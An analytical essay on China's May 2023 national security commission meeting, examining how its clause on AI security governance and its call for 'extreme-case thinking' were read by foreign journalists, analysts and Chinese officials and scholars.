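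Goodrich concludes that Xi is building a fortress economy, probably because he sees a growing risk of geopolitical or even armed conflict. The strongest evidence that he is building one is the government's 2024 plan to sell one trillion yuan of very long-term bonds, with more to follow in later years, to pay for major national strategies and "security capabilities" in key fields.

The step from "extreme" to "war" is less certain, because Goodrich relies heavily on Chinese commentators who wrote after the May 2023 meeting. The projects, such as grain stores, oil reserves, water networks and emergency centres, would help in a war, but also in a drought or another pandemic. Goodrich acknowledges that officials sometimes use "extreme situations" for natural disasters, and he mentions, as pure speculation, that foreign hostility could be a convenient excuse for policies Xi wanted anyway.

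In Goodrich's account, the programme mostly covers food, energy, raw materials, supply chains and reserves, and later versions add data infrastructure and cyber security. It includes technology mostly as something China might be unable to buy, and does not cover governing the risks of AI, which is the subject of the AI clause.

### The climate of spring 2023

The leadership had become much more pessimistic about the outside world by the time the commission met. Kewalramani notes that Xi's report to the 2017 party congress still described a period of "strategic opportunity" with bright prospects, while his 2022 report said that opportunities and risks existed side by side and that unforeseen events might come at any time. Kewalramani attributes the change mainly to a rapidly worsening external environment.

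American chip controls were a large part of that. On 7 October 2022, nine days before the congress opened, the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI models, and of the equipment for making such chips. Xi told the congress that attempts to suppress and contain China "may escalate at any time", in the English text quoted in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025).

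The main document in that publication is an excerpt from a handbook on the security doctrine. The commission's office wrote the handbook and published it in April 2022, six months before the controls. The translators' notes define one of its terms, "key core technologies", as technologies that give a strategic advantage to whoever controls them. Leaders mostly use the term for things that Chinese firms can't make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. The commission's staff were thus concerned about technology well before the AI clause, and much of that concern was about depending on foreigners.

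In March 2023, during the annual session of the legislature and its advisory body, Xi accused the United States of "all-round containment and suppression of China". Kewalramani calls this a rare direct charge, since Xi usually left it to others to name countries. The *People's Daily* printed it under a headline about guiding private business, which suggests how far security had spread into economic policy. In the same remarks, Xi urged officials to keep their resolve and adjust their tactics.

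The legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April, for the first time since 2014. The revision, in force from 1 July, widened the definition of espionage and the range of possible targets. Greitens notes that it might cover companies' ordinary activities in China. Around the same time, the authorities detained employees of at least two foreign firms and cut back outside access to data that academics and market researchers had been using.

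Together these events explain the worst-case passage rather well. China's leaders felt encircled and had watched Western governments freeze Russia's foreign reserves the year before, so they had obvious reasons to ask officials to imagine something worse than the usual worst case. In February 2023, Xi had told the Politburo that China must strengthen its "survivability" so that no storm could delay or interrupt its national rejuvenation.

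They explain the AI clause less well. The espionage law and the limits on access may explain why the commission was concerned about data, which appears in the same clause. The chip controls concern AI directly, but they pushed policy towards building more of it. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes how Beijing's city government responded that spring. The city called the need for computing power "urgent", arranged for Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool capacity for developers of large models, and planned to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A shortage of chips doesn't obviously create a need for better "security governance" of AI.

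### AI in leadership texts before the meeting

Chinese AI policy has addressed risk almost from the start, but alongside the goal of growth. The State Council's 2017 plan for the industry, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as a disruptive technology that could change employment, violate privacy, create problems in international relations and affect economic security and social stability. Under the plan, the government would develop AI "vigorously" while keeping it safe, reliable and controllable.

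The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. The official summary, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is mostly about catching up in basic research, training talent and using AI in factories, hospitals and care for the elderly. In the one sentence about danger, near the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Just before that, he had asked for the "deep application" of AI in public security. The passage therefore combines preventing AI's risks with using AI for policing, much as the 2023 readout pairs AI governance with "technology empowerment".

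Chinese leaders kept using this wording. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a 2025 collection of specialists' comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI trace the leadership's language about safe and controllable AI to the 2018 session. That language had appeared in the State Council's plan a year earlier, so Xi was probably repeating established policy in 2018.

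By late 2021 AI had also entered the security documents, first in the *People's Daily* list of September and then at the Politburo meeting of 18 November, which reviewed the secret National Security Strategy for 2021–25. The Politburo's line is much closer to the May 2023 clause than anything in the AI policy documents. It also helps show whether the 2023 clause covers two fields ("network data" and AI) or three (networks, data and AI). Xinhua's Chinese text of the 2021 readout lists network security, data security and AI security as separate items, each with its own *anquan* and divided by list commas. Unless the drafters changed their minds in the next eighteen months, the 2023 clause is a compressed version of that list. Three fields is therefore clearly the better reading, and "internet data" in Xinhua's English is probably a mistranslation.

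The commission seems to have taken other points besides AI from the 2021 readout. In 2021 the Politburo asked for more attention to coordination, legal thinking, technology's "enabling power" and grassroots work, and the same four points appear together in May 2023. The Politburo also put political security first, called for a favourable external environment and the "deep integration" of development and security, and asked for more security education. Much of the 2023 readout reads like a shorter version of the earlier one, which is unsurprising because the strategy still had two and a half years to run.

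Xi's congress report of October 2022 fits this pattern less well. Greitens counts 91 mentions of "security" in it and notes that national security had its own section for the first time. That section lists fields in which the party would strengthen its protections: the economy, major infrastructure, finance, networks, data, biology, resources, nuclear, space and the sea. Networks and data are separate items, and AI is not on the list. AI appears elsewhere in the report, among the industries that Xi wanted as new engines of growth.

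Yet the 2023 readout presents all five of the commission's tasks, including AI, as carrying out the congress's decisions. Someone therefore put AI on the security list after October 2022. They may have been responding to ChatGPT, which came out less than six weeks after the congress closed, or restoring the item from the 2021 strategy.

Chinese regulators were responding to chatbots before the May meeting. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) on 11 April 2023. The draft required generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and banned content that might subvert state power. Providers would have to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. If a system produced forbidden content, they would have three months to retrain it or otherwise prevent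 a recurrence. The draft also covered privacy, discrimination, intellectual property and false information. The final version, published in July, was more lenient.

The draft gives some support to a political reading of the AI clause, since the regulator's first security concern was what chatbots told the public. The regulator's rules for recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022, and its rules for synthetic media such as deepfakes since January 2023, so there was already a level of governance to raise.

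On 28 April the Politburo held its regular meeting on the economy. Its readout had one sentence on AI, which in Heide's translation calls on officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it, and attach importance to preventing risks. General AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. Heide finds that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

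Journalists and analysts read this sentence differently. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* opened by reporting that the leaders had made their concerns public. Heide saw mainly a shift in favour of the technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. Heide's reading is more convincing, because the sentence puts development first and gives it two of the three parts, and the city of Beijing followed up within weeks with plans for computing power, data and research.

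Those city plans did include safety. Beijing's city government wanted independent non-profit bodies to build tests for AI models, and security assessments for models able to influence public opinion on a large scale. It also wanted research on "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. City officials were therefore already using a technical idea of AI safety in the same month that the commission wrote its clause. This weakens the claim that *anquan* in May 2023 could only mean censorship or espionage, though it doesn't prove that the commission had technical safety in mind.

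### What the commission changed

The Politburo's April sentence on general AI covered both development and risk, while the commission's May clause covered only security. The most likely reason is the division of work between the two bodies, since the April meeting dealt with the economy and the commission deals with security. Xi and his three deputies on the commission all sit on the Politburo, and nothing suggests that they had turned against general AI in the 32 days between the meetings.

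AI was somewhat more prominent in 2023 than in 2021, when it was the last of four items in a sentence that began with controlling COVID-19. In 2023 the pandemic and biosecurity were no longer listed, and AI shared one of only five tasks with networks and data. But the Politburo had told officials in 2021 to "accelerate" their work on AI security, and the commission did not repeat that word.

The nearest thing to an earlier link between worst-case planning and AI is Xi's January 2019 speech on bottom-line thinking. In one sentence of its section on science and technology, he called for faster construction of an early-warning and monitoring system for technological security, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving cars, drones and service robots. AI comes first in the list, and the call for an early-warning system came four years before the commission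 adopted a document on a national system of that kind. In one respect the speech links worst-case planning and AI more closely than the 2023 readout does, because the whole speech was about preparing for major risks.

Still, Xi did not describe any disaster that AI might cause. The Chinese text ties the list of technologies to the legislation, and only loosely to the warning system. The list includes service robots, so it was hardly meant as a catalogue of extreme scenarios. Most of the section is about fixing problems in China's research system, such as duplicated funding and scattered laboratories.

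Two days later Xin Ming, a party theorist, set out the "bottom lines" for officials in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. CCAS, an Indian research centre, summarises his list: no one may challenge party rule, the financial system must not collapse, the country must control key technologies, and no one may breach environmental limits or sacrifice core national interests. Xin's concern about technology was that China might not control what it needed, and he did not mention the possibility that nobody could control it.

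## How foreign journalists and analysts read the meeting

The first foreign reports came out within a day of the meeting and emphasised different things. One news agency reported a warning about AI, and another reported a plan to tighten state control over it. Other reporters barely mentioned AI and wrote about a leadership preparing for trouble at home and abroad. Specialists in Chinese politics mostly saw the next stage of a programme Xi had been running for years. They all relied on the same readout, in Chinese or in English, so the differences come from what they selected from it and the context they added.

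### A warning about AI

The Associated Press began its report by saying that the party had "warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". Strictly speaking, the commission told officials to improve the security governance of AI. A reader can infer from that instruction that someone saw risks, but the AP reported the inference as an explicit warning.

The agency reversed the order of the readout, quoting the AI clause first and the worst-case sentence soon after. This made the supposed warning sound graver, and many readers must have thought the extreme scenarios were about AI.

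By coincidence, on the same Tuesday the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Associated Press wrote that the Chinese readout "followed" this warning.

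If the meeting followed the web page published that day, it did so only by hours, since CGTN had an English summary of the meeting online before 10 a.m. New York time. The commission would not have called a meeting of this rank, with at least two policy documents to adopt, in response to a page published the same day. Its staff could have known about a March open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked for a six-month pause in AI development, but nothing in the readout refers to it.

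The agency's report opens by presenting the party as warning the world about AI, but the rest is more careful. It covers "possible social and political harms", the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs and dissidents, and the danger of AI in control of weapons, financial tools or power grids. It closes with two security scholars, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who had just criticised China's "blithe attitude toward technological risk" in *Foreign Affairs*.

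The only quotation in the report that sounds like fear of AI escaping human control is the *Beijing Youth Daily* line about AI's "safety, reliability and ability to control", which is not in the readout and probably goes back to Xi's remarks in 2018. The line is weaker evidence of that fear than the English suggests. Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that senior leaders had used the phrase for years, in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. If he is right, "controllable" AI may have meant AI that China controls, not AI that follows instructions.

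Newspapers that ran the agency's story added their own headlines. The agency had written that the party warned of AI risks "while" calling for stronger security measures. The Los Angeles Times version portrayed China as alarmed. It presented the measures as a response to the risks and cut the worst-case quotation before the high winds and storms, so the remainder could easily be read as a statement about technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) ran almost the same text under a headline about Xi seeking a "balance between progress and protection", which portrayed China as weighing benefits against risks.

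Geo News' *China's President Xi seeks to keep powerful AI on tight leash* (2023) is the clearest case of a headline joining the two passages. The Pakistani broadcaster ran the sentence about worst-case scenarios directly beneath the headline and opened the article with the "possible deadly fallout" of AI. Anyone who read only the top of the page would have concluded that Xi was preparing China for an AI catastrophe.

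In the trade press, *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight* (Yao, 2023) covered the extinction statement and the Chinese meeting together, under a line wrongly announcing that this time China had joined the signatories. A few Chinese scientists had signed, but the government had not. One of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the March letter and the May statement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yao's article contradicts its headline, since it describes Xi's instructions as serving China's "sovereign security, rather than global safety".

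Without the headlines, the case for alarm depends on reading the broad word *anquan* as including loss of control, which is a possible reading but not a necessary one.

### Tighter state control

AFP's *China's Xi, officials call for tighter controls over AI* (2023), which The Guardian also ran, reported that Xi and other officials wanted "greater state oversight" of AI as part of work to counter "dangerous storms". The phrase "as part of" is AFP's own. It links AI to the storms, as Geo News's headline does more crudely, and probably explains why so many later readers remember the two as connected.

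The rest of the claim is more accurate. "Greater state oversight" is a fair paraphrase of an order to raise the level of security governance, which is mostly the state making rules and supervising those who must follow them. AFP also had good evidence from that spring in the draft rules on generative AI, which set political limits on content, and in the wider campaign against foreign consultancies. Beijing had also called deepfakes a danger to "national security and social stability".

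The agency overstated the draft rules, describing them as a draft law that would require a security assessment for "all AI products". They were a regulator's proposal for generative AI services offered to the public.

The report that began with state control also left out the best evidence for its interpretation, which is that the readout lists political security first among the tasks, immediately before AI. The Associated Press led with the risks of the technology but quoted the two together, so its report gave more support to the view that the AI clause was about keeping the party in power.

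Yao's contrast between sovereign security and global safety fits the control reading, and it describes the commission accurately, since the commission is responsible only for China's security. But it combines two distinctions, national versus global and security versus safety. A government can worry about an AI system failing in its own power grid without caring much about other countries' grids, and that would be a national concern about safety in the ordinary engineering sense.

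Later evidence favours the political reading of *anquan* in AI policy, at least for companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined new standards that ten of the 17 signatories of a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety had helped to write, along with two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety. It concluded that the pledge's language about safety and security probably refers to a party-led effort that "puts political security first". The study is about a company pledge and appeared two years after the meeting, so it can't establish what the commission meant. It does show how easily people who work on technical safety and people who police content end up drafting the same document.

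But the regulator softened its rules before issuing them in July 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report for the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, attributes the change to industry feedback and takes it as a signal that the government supported more capable models. It adds that complying with the rules still costs companies more than complying with most other countries' rules. So the state controlled AI more tightly by the end of the summer than at the start of the year, but less tightly than AFP had reason to expect in May.

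### Preparation for conflict

CNN's report fits only loosely with the warnings of war it is sometimes grouped with. In *Xi Jinping tells China’s national security chiefs to prepare for ‘worst case’*, Gan described a party hardening itself against "any perceived internal and external threats", and listed a struggling economy before the hostile world outside. Most of the supporting detail concerns foreign business in China: raids on the consultancy Bain and the due diligence firm Mintz, and the detention of an employee of the drug company Astellas, the 17th Japanese national held since the counter-espionage law of 2014. The article's most warlike words, "actual combat", come from a literal translation of the phrase about practical use. The article mentions AI at the end of one sentence, after early warning and education.

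Other outlets linked the warning to tensions with foreign powers, but the readout names no foreign country. The Washington Times (2023) set it "amid growing tensions with the United States", and PTI added the European Union. Reporters were surely right that Washington was on the leaders' minds, given what Xi had said about American containment in March, but they added that context themselves. PTI also had Xi warning "citizens" to prepare, although the passage concerns people on the "national security front", which means officials. The change matters because governments normally tell their security services to plan for the worst, but usually tell the public to do so only when they expect a war.

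On 12 June, The Wall Street Journal made the fullest case that Xi was preparing China for conflict. The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2023) lists the headline as "Xi Prepares China for 'Extreme' Scenarios, Including Conflict With the West". The article's opening, quoted in Political Wire's *Xi Prepares China for ‘Extreme’ Scenarios* (2023), says Xi was "stepping up his effort to gird China for conflict" just as the US and Chinese governments were cautiously resuming high-level talks. Its evidence was that he had twice told the nation since late May to prepare for extremes.

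China Economic Review's *Xi urges China to prepare for ‘extreme’ scenarios* covers both the commission's meeting and Xi's visit to an industrial park in Inner Mongolia a week later. During the visit, Xi said that building up the domestic market would keep the economy running "under extreme circumstances". According to the article, he had "extended that concept to the economic arena".

The economic formula Xi repeated in Inner Mongolia dates from the pandemic and predates the commission's "extreme-case thinking". Two remarks about extremes a week apart do suggest something about the leadership's mood, but they are poor evidence that a single new idea was spreading from security into economics.

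The summary also leaves out half of Xi's sentence. *中共鞏固國家安全的新趨勢*, a Taiwanese study of Chinese security policy by Gong Xiangsheng and Liang Shuyuan (2023), quotes him as adding that a strong domestic market does not conflict with taking part in the international economy. He may have said so to reassure investors, but it would be an awkward thing to say if he were telling the country to prepare for a break with the West.

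Military analysts read the economic remark more narrowly. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington, in its *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, June 16, 2023* (2023), judged that the remark was likely part of a long-term push for an economy that could resist sanctions. A country might want such an economy because it plans to start a war, because it fears another country will, or simply because it saw Russia's reserves frozen.

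The conflict reading soon reached Congress through USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2023), a chapter in the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on China. According to the chapter, party leaders portray their country as facing "extreme scenarios" and are preparing society for long competition with the United States, up to and including war. The chapter ties this language to Xi's repeated calls for the army to prepare for war, which are better evidence of military intentions than anything in the May readout. USCC's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024) is more cautious about the phrase. It takes "extreme scenario thinking" as a sign that policymakers are working through "a wide range of scenarios", including the consequences of their own actions.

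The 2024 version is closer to the Chinese. Planning for extremes certainly includes war over Taiwan, which a national security commission has presumably considered. But the people who read the meeting this way said almost nothing about AI, and China Economic Review's summary of the Journal article doesn't mention it. The commission asked for better AI governance. If it had been thinking of AI mainly as a weapon, or as something that American sanctions could cut off, it would probably have asked for more AI, chips or computing power instead.

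### Continuity and practical capability

Greitens published her analysis at the end of August, three months after the meeting, when she could cite some early results to support her view of Xi's remarks as a roadmap for policy. That month the Ministry of State Security opened an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and asked the public in its first post to help report spies. Later in August it publicised two alleged CIA cases. Greitens suggests that this new openness may have come from the commission's document on security education. The timing is consistent with that, but the ministry may well have opened the account anyway.

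Her essay makes the meeting seem less dramatic than the other reports do. Several news outlets treated Xi's remark that security difficulties had increased significantly as the main story, but she notes in brackets that he had said so before. She identifies four areas in which policy was changing: the balance between security and development, counter-espionage, security education, and the use of foreign policy to protect the regime. AI is not one of the four, and her account of the meeting mentions it only in part of one sentence, as something "the meeting also emphasized".

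Bishop, who published within a day, put more weight on where policy was heading. He wrote that "everything in Xi's PRC is national security" and that security appeared to be "winning out over the economics side". This is a judgement about several years of policy, and the readout alone doesn't establish it, since the commission called for development and security to be deeply integrated. Gan quoted the remark in her CNN report alongside accounts of raids and detentions, which makes it read like a comment on them. In *The National Security Commission Meets*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, Blanchette, the host, also took up the economic side, discussing the readout with DiPippo, a researcher from the think tank's economics programme, and Polk, the head of economic research at a consultancy.

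Bishop's judgement that security was taking priority over the economy fits the treatment of foreign consultancies better than that of AI, which was an important exception to any such general trend. A month before the meeting, the Politburo called for the development of general AI and mentioned risk last. Two months after the meeting, the regulator relaxed its draft rules.

Gong and Liang, of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taiwan, read the call for "actual combat" capability as an instruction to the bureaucracy. In their account, the commission spent its early years establishing its own authority, the duties of local party committees, a chain of command and coordination between departments. Once those were in place, the 2022 congress turned to making the system work well, and the May 2023 meeting named practical capability as the first step. Chen Yixin, the minister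 of state security, then made three inspection trips to local offices and pressed them on "practical" skills, teams and institutions, using that word each time.

Gong and Liang cite the control of information as evidence of progress. Foreign users lost much of their access to China's main database of academic papers, and the Ministry of State Security targeted consultancies and, in September, published an exposé of American hacking methods. Gong and Liang see several agencies working toward the same goal, even if this scares off foreign investment. They also think Cai Qi's appointment as a deputy chair will help, because he heads the party's General Office and can check whether departments are following instructions.

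The analysts are still concerned about the storm language. They take "extreme-case thinking" as a sign that the leadership is pessimistic, and they conclude from the Inner Mongolia speech that planning for extremes had already begun. A state can improve its administrative procedures because it expects a war. Their reading is less dramatic than the Wall Street Journal's headline, but the evidence for it is better.

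Unlike the news agencies, the chapter presents AI as a tool. It summarises Chen's argument that big data and AI are changing security work and should help security agencies act before a threat materialises, and connects this with the commission's call for "technology empowerment" and its document on early warning. The three laws it examines cover legislation, counter-espionage and foreign relations. It does not use the July 2023 rules on generative AI as evidence, though they would have been the obvious place to see how the AI clause was applied.

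### The missing line in AI safety research

People who study Chinese thinking about the dangers of AI have mostly not used the meeting in their work, which suggests that it was not a landmark in that thinking. Sheehan's 2024 account of how Chinese views on AI safety changed runs from a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence to a party document of July 2024. It does not mention the meeting, though it includes much smaller events, such as a one-day forum in Beijing in June 2023.

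In Sheehan's chronology, concern began among scientists around 2020, spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared, and reached the leadership's public statements in October 2023, when Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the scientists' worries had reached policymakers before then. The May 2023 sentence came from a body that Xi chairs, so it would have been valuable evidence on this question if it had specified a danger.

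His method for reading the 2024 document helps explain the omission. He infers what *anquan* means there from the items around it, which include disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, and concludes that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. In the commission's readout, the nearest items are political security, networks and data. Applying the same method to that list suggests a less technical and more political meaning, though five short tasks are limited evidence.

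Concordia AI's 160-page report of October 2023 covered Chinese regulation, technical research and expert opinion. Its executive summary, reposted as *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative but not the commission. It does use one of the commission's two terms for worst-case planning, noting that several leading Chinese experts had applied "bottom-line thinking" to advanced AI, and the report compares the idea to the European precautionary principle. So Chinese scientists and policy scholars were making the link between worst-case planning and AI in 2023 that headline writers imposed on the commission's readout.

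Zhou and colleagues updated the report in May 2024. The update covered developments after October 2023, so its omission of the May 2023 meeting means little. Their more relevant general finding was that top leaders were promoting faster development and stronger security together, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", meaning the dangers of the most advanced systems. Their organisation had looked for such a focus in two reports and is unlikely to have missed it in a statement from the commission.

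The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, compiled its collection in July 2026 to show that China was willing to cooperate on the problem. A line from Xi's own security commission would have supported that case, so this omission is the most telling one. The collection instead uses statements such as one by China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in July 2023 compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button.

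One innocent explanation for the omission is that the collection is about diplomacy, and the commission was giving domestic orders. That explanation became weaker in October 2026, when MIRI added a domestic document, a framework from China's cybersecurity standards body that discusses AI improving itself beyond human control. The compilers were evidently willing to use texts written for Chinese readers if they described a danger, which the AI clause does not. They may also have just forgotten the clause, and its omission from a three-page memo is weak evidence of their reasons.

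### Many reports from one source

Foreign coverage of the meeting drew on fewer sources than the number of articles suggests. The Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and The Christian Science Monitor all published the same agency report about a warning on AI. That report, AFP's and Gan's all relied on Xinhua's summary for what happened in the room, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond that summary.

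An outlet's usual subject also affected how much attention it gave to AI. The two agencies led with the AI clause in a week when ChatGPT and the risk of human extinction were widely discussed, while specialists in Chinese security gave it a few words. The specialists were probably mostly right and the agencies mostly following a fashion, but people who have spent years studying party institutions may pass over a new technology. Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023), a briefing published two days after the meeting, put AI in its title. The consultancy follows the party closely, but it wrote the briefing for subscribers interested in technology policy.

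Reports from the time are good evidence of the mood in late May 2023, when a raid on a consultancy, a draft rule on chatbots and a speech about storms all seemed connected. They also show how the AI clause came to be associated with catastrophe within about 48 hours, mostly in headlines and opening sentences. They offer little more than plausible guesses about the commission's motives. AFP, the Associated Press and Gan quote Xi and the commission only through state media, and none of them quotes a Chinese official explaining what the clause was for.

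## How Chinese officials and scholars explained it

Chinese officials and scholars wrote a good deal about national security around the time of the meeting, but none of the main texts explains the AI clause. Some cover security doctrine in general, a few discuss the sentence on worst-case scenarios, and others discuss AI without mentioning the commission. They still show which dangers people in or near the security system had in mind when discussing AI.

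### Chen Yixin before the meeting

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service, is the most senior of these authors. His long article on the new security pattern in *Qiushi* is dated 15 April 2023, six weeks before the commission met. One Western account dates it to the day of the meeting, which can't be right. *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义* (Fu Xiaoqiang, 2024) cites it from the eighth issue of 2023, and an English summary, *Minister of State Security explains the new security pattern*, records it on the Chinese essay site Aisixiang on 18 April. Chen was therefore explaining the general doctrine rather than the readout of the meeting.

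Hebei University of Technology's *2024年政治理论学习参考资料汇编（第4期）* (2024), a study pack from the university's party propaganda department, contains the full text without Chen's name. AI comes up twice in the text, first as a field to protect. Chen sorts the fields of national security into groups. The priorities are political, economic, territorial, social, network and financial security, supported by military, scientific and cultural security. The next group covers food, ecology, resources, nuclear security and overseas interests. The last group, the "new-type fields", includes AI, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology.

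The order may only reflect when each field was added to the doctrine. But Chen placed networks in the first group and AI in the last, and six weeks later the commission put them in the same clause. Either AI had quickly become a higher priority or the clause came from officials outside Chen's ministry, perhaps the internet regulators.

Chen's second mention presents AI as a tool for the security agencies, the side of his thinking that Gong and Liang emphasised. He wants his service to have more advanced means of winning in attack and defence. He also asks for bottom-line thinking in building the "firmest barrier" for technology empowerment. This comes close to applying worst-case planning to AI, but he is discussing the security agencies' own technology, and he doesn't explain what the barrier should keep out.

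The article recommends combining prevention with "responding to extremes" (*yingdui jiduan*), so the ministry was already using the idea of "extreme-case thinking" in April, though the article doesn't contain that phrase. Chen also describes risks merging, piling up and setting each other off, which fits the readout's "complexes" of security risks.

The same study pack includes another essay, unsigned but written from the ministry's point of view. It calls for revising the Counter-Espionage Law, so it must predate the legislature's revision of that law in late April 2023. It lists twenty fields of national security, ending with AI and data.

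### Chen Yixin after the meeting

By contrast, Chen's April 2024 essay for the doctrine's tenth anniversary does take up the worst-case sentence. In the Chinese text, he describes bottom-line thinking and extreme-case thinking as part of the "central task" of national security. The English translation has only "bottom-line thinking". Chen also restores the two old sayings that the commission dropped in 2023. The commission's drafters probably cut them just to shorten the sentence, since a minister could put them back beside the new phrase a year later.

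Chen repeats much of the readout almost word for word, including its line about "real combat and practical use", but he omits the AI clause. He lists the commission's document on security education among the decade's achievements and names no document on AI. That is weak evidence that no AI document existed, because he doesn't name the commission's document on early warning either.

Chen mentions AI as a danger in one sentence of the essay, writing that officials must prevent and control "non-traditional" risks such as biology, data and AI to avoid "black swans" (rare shocks) and "grey rhinos" (obvious dangers that people ignore). No other official text from these two years comes as close to including AI in worst-case planning. But the sentence covers every risk that might affect national security, and Chen doesn't say what an AI black swan would be.

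Chen's ministry has five main tasks, which are "struggles" against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. The struggle against subversion includes guarding ideology, and the one against hegemony includes mastering key technologies and resisting foreign attempts to cut China off from supplies. AI is not among the five, but Chen derives them from the responsibilities of the state security agencies, so its absence may only mean that governing AI was another agency's job. He does want those agencies to use AI, and asks them to gather huge amounts of data, exploit strong computing power and develop better algorithms.

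AI became more prominent in Chen's April 2025 essay. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), it is the only technology he names in a paragraph on technological change. He describes its development as "explosive", accuses advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and warns that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the balance of power and the way states govern. He also calls for stronger risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

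Concordia AI takes that last phrase as a sign that Chen was worried about losing control of AI. This is possible, but Chen had just complained about foreign blockades, so the phrase could also mean Chinese control of the technology, as Sheehan says it can. Chen's essays show AI becoming a higher priority for the ministry, and another followed in 2026. Most of that change came after the commission's meeting, so the later essays are poor evidence of what the commission thought in May 2023.

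### The regulator and the ministry on AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI, published a book on Xi's ideas about the internet in July 2023. Its fifth chapter, translated as *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology* (2023), deals with cybersecurity. The chapter presents AI mainly as a cause of data risk because, together with 5G, blockchain and internet-connected devices, it greatly increases the amount of data in circulation, and with it the opportunities for attack. The chapter describes interception, tampering, forgery and leaks, as well as companies that help fraudsters by collecting too much personal information and failing to protect it.

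This fits the AI clause well, since the clause puts AI next to networks and data. But the chapter explains the general doctrine, and its instructions on networks and data come from the 20th Party Congress, whose security list didn't include AI. The regulator may well have finished writing before the commission met. The book also has a separate chapter on internet content, so the regulator's emphasis on data here doesn't mean it was relaxed about ideology.

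The Ministry of State Security gave a fuller account of AI's dangers in November 2023. In the summary by Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), the ministry warned of the following:

- AI could help intruders steal large amounts of sensitive information and attack chosen targets covertly.
- Attackers could "poison" training data, causing smart cars to crash or turning public sentiment in a harmful direction.
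- Autonomous weapons could hide who had launched an attack.
- By replacing human labour, AI could affect economic, social and even political security.

The list mixes espionage, accidents, war, unemployment and public opinion, which shows how much the ministry could fit under *anquan*. A car crash could be a national security matter if somebody had caused it by tampering with data. But every technical failure in the summary results from a human attack, and the summary doesn't mention a system escaping human control through a flaw of its own.

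The ministry proposed clearer laws, more care from companies, international cooperation and greater state use of technology. Global Times linked the warning to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched the month before, and not to the commission's meeting. The ministry continued to address the subject. Lan (2025), in *AI*, discusses a warning about data poisoning that the ministry posted on its WeChat account nearly two years later.

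### The experts on the night

*Global Times* published a report on the meeting within hours, just before 1 a.m. on 31 May. It quoted Li Wei, a security specialist at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. Li said officials should apply the worst-case and extreme-case mindset to the South China Sea and Taiwan. He listed international and regional conflicts, terrorism and trade protectionism as the challenges facing China, and mentioned American sanctions on key technologies.

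Li's comments are the most direct Chinese explanation of the worst-case sentence, and they support the conflict reading better than anything in the readout. But Li was one expert speaking to an English-language newspaper that often addresses foreign governments, and he may have wanted those governments to hear about Taiwan. He also said at least as much about China's diplomacy, including its part in reconciling Saudi Arabia and Iran, as about the dangers.

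The report repeats the AI clause directly after political security, but none of its experts comments on it. The editors could surely have found a striking quotation about ChatGPT that week if they had wanted one, so they probably didn't think the clause needed explaining.

### Dangers named by scholars

Chinese academics who wrote about ChatGPT and national security in 2023 were very concerned about ideological influence. In *A Reshaped World*, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that AI gives a country "discursive power", meaning influence over what people read and believe. They say that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms and content preferences holds this power, and that ideological penetration is harder to notice in ordinary conversation with a chatbot than in older propaganda. They wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, so their article dates from roughly the same time as the commission's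 meeting.

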